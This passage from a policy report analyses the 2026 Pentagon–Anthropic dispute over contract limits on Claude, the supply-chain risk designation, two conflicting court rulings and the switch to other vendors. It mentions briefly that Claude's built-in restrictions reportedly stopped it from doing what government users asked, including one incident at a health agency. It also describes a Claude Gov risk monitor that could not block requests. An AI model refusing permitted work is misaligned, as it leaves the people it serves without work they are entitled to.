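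Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Anyone left to do the work of ten people would have good reason to want an assistant. Hegseth's decision to cut the staff would have created that workload, even though the result would look like demand from the staff.

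Nobody has shown that the full team would have spotted the school, but its members were among the few people whose job was to ask about civilians while everyone around them was under pressure to supply targets. Commanders wanted to keep this checkpoint, though one might expect them to resent it. By August 2026, after American strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in Iran and Yemen, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program.

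## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models more freely than Anthropic would allow, and it banned the models when the company refused. Companies that sell AI usually want their customers to use more of it, and this is the clearest case in this report of a customer wanting wider use than the seller would permit.

### Two limits in a contract

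US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied them, through partner companies, with models called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 the terms allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. They ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the AI would choose and attack targets without a person deciding, and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), one of two rulings on the dispute. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

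The limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A monitor in Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If an agency had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic could have objected only after hearing about it from someone else.

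For most of this time the Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

### From "any lawful use" to a ban

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it must first drop every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

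On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into a general policy. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Under such a term, the law limits what the military may do with a model, and the supplier can't add limits of its own. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **February 24:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits.
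- **February 26:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **February 27:** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.
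- **March 4:** Anthropic received the letter. That morning the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, had written that "we are very close here".
- **March 9:** Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that it was essential.

### Who should decide

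The government's main argument is that if a supplier can forbid a lawful use, it holds part of a power that belongs to the public. Voters elect the president, who appoints the people who run the military, and Congress writes the laws that bind them, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

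There is also a practical argument that commanders can't plan around a tool if its maker might object in the middle of a war. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. He is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute and also filed a brief supporting the government.

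Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A use can therefore be lawful because legislators didn't foresee it. For example, a person's purchases, journeys and social media posts may each reveal little, but software that combines them for everyone in the country could reveal a great deal.

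Anthropic also claimed a seller's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it didn't want Claude on Anthropic's terms.

The complaint about a veto is much stronger when a use depends on a phone call during an operation than when the limit is fixed. The Pentagon knows about a fixed limit before it signs, and it can buy another product for the uses the limit rules out. But if every good supplier set the same limit, a few companies would in effect make military policy, and the government would have reason to object.

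Anthropic's reliability argument may not hold permanently, because models are improving fast and one may eventually pass any reasonable test for this work. Its argument about surveillance doesn't depend on what Claude can do, and a better model would make the problem worse. For now, the government's own lawyers have given the reliability argument some support. At a July hearing, they said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but the same difficulty is also a reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill.

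### Two courts, two answers

The courts didn't have to decide whether the limits were wise. They had to decide whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on them, and they reached opposite conclusions under different laws:

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A 2010 law on military purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
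| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| **Does the law require hostile intent?** | Yes, it covers an "adversary" who might commit sabotage | No |
| **Why did the government act?** | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond?** | No | Yes |

Lin found that the designation rested on little more than a four-page memo by Michael. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Lin also pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite the alleged risk of sabotage, and later discussed working with it on its new model, Mythos. She blocked the designation but left the Pentagon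 free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the other designation, citing an "active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges relied partly on restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such incident at a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and says Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

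The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority read these words broadly, so that "manipulate" can mean just to control skillfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On this reading, what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to target "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk once it is willing and able to enforce a limit the department considers unreasonable. The quotations come from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

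The majority is right that a system that refuses an order during a battle has failed, whatever its maker intended. But Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it wouldn't permit, whereas saboteurs hide what they are doing. Henderson's reading accounts for that difference better. The Pentagon could have responded to an open disagreement by not renewing the contract.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until they agree, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

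### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said that month that the move was about two-thirds complete and had caused minimal disruption, MeriTalk reports. By September 10, 90% of the classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

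If these figures are right, the Pentagon replaced most of its use of a model that its secretary had called exquisite in about six months, during a war in which it was using AI heavily. Michael had a reason to make this sound easy, since he had led the negotiations and written the memo behind the designation. The Pentagon had also given itself six months, so officials didn't expect to switch suppliers immediately. The last tenth may be the hardest to replace. The break also wasn't complete. Press reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

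### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's memo applies to all new AI contracts, so a supplier that signs one presumably accepts "any lawful use". Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

OpenAI appears to have kept some protection. According to a press account of an internal memo by Amodei, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he was writing about his main rival on the day it won the business. Lin's ruling doesn't explain how the layer works, and outsiders can't easily examine such contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

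How much OpenAI's software layer restrains the Pentagon depends more on how it works than on what the parties call it. If it can block a request to track a million Americans, it may restrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract did, because Anthropic had no way to enforce its terms. If it only records the request, or if the Pentagon can switch it off, OpenAI has kept very little control over how the Pentagon uses its technology.

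### Whether the limits stopped anything

There is no public evidence that the two limits ever stopped the Pentagon from doing something it had tried to do with Claude. They did obstruct the planned deployment on GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon had other models to put there, so the main effect of Anthropic's refusal was that the company lost the work.

This is displacement, as when Palantir took over from Google on Project Maven, and Anthropic's two limits no longer cover the work that moved. Anthropic already allowed most of that work, such as analyzing intelligence. Nobody has shown that autonomous warfare or mass surveillance moved to another supplier, or that the military was using any of these models for them.

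A limit set by one seller can hold only if the customer can't easily buy elsewhere. Suppose four companies make models good enough for the Pentagon, and each has an even chance of refusing a particular use, whatever the others do. The chance that all four refuse is 1 in 16 (0.5⁴). The sellers also compete, so each knows that if it refuses, a rival will probably get the contract. They are in much the same position as the two insurers deciding whether to keep human review.

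The designation further raised the cost of refusing. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company feared that the full set of penalties would cost it billions in 2026 revenue. A loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Her ruling should somewhat reassure those members, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives them reason to worry.

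The Pentagon still has its own rules, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but it can rewrite that directive itself. "Any lawful use" removed a contractual limit that the Pentagon could not change without Anthropic's agreement.

### What the demand doesn't prove

The Pentagon gave up a model it valued rather than accept two restrictions, so its leaders clearly cared about being free of them. That doesn't prove they planned to use Claude in autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. They may have objected on principle, or to having to call a company for permission during an operation. Albergotti, reporting on Maven, also found no sign that the military wanted to remove people from its targeting decisions altogether.

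The case is good evidence against vendor push, at least for these two uses, because Anthropic, the seller, was holding back. It was otherwise keen to supply the military. It had loosened its terms, and after the ban it offered free help with securing critical software.

The demand to remove the limits came from Hegseth and Michael, so it was management demand at the highest level. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that analysts or soldiers had asked for this. Anthropic said that outside the negotiations it had heard only praise for Claude's performance from its government customers, though users who ran into a limit might have complained to their commanders instead of the company. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they no longer use or command these systems.
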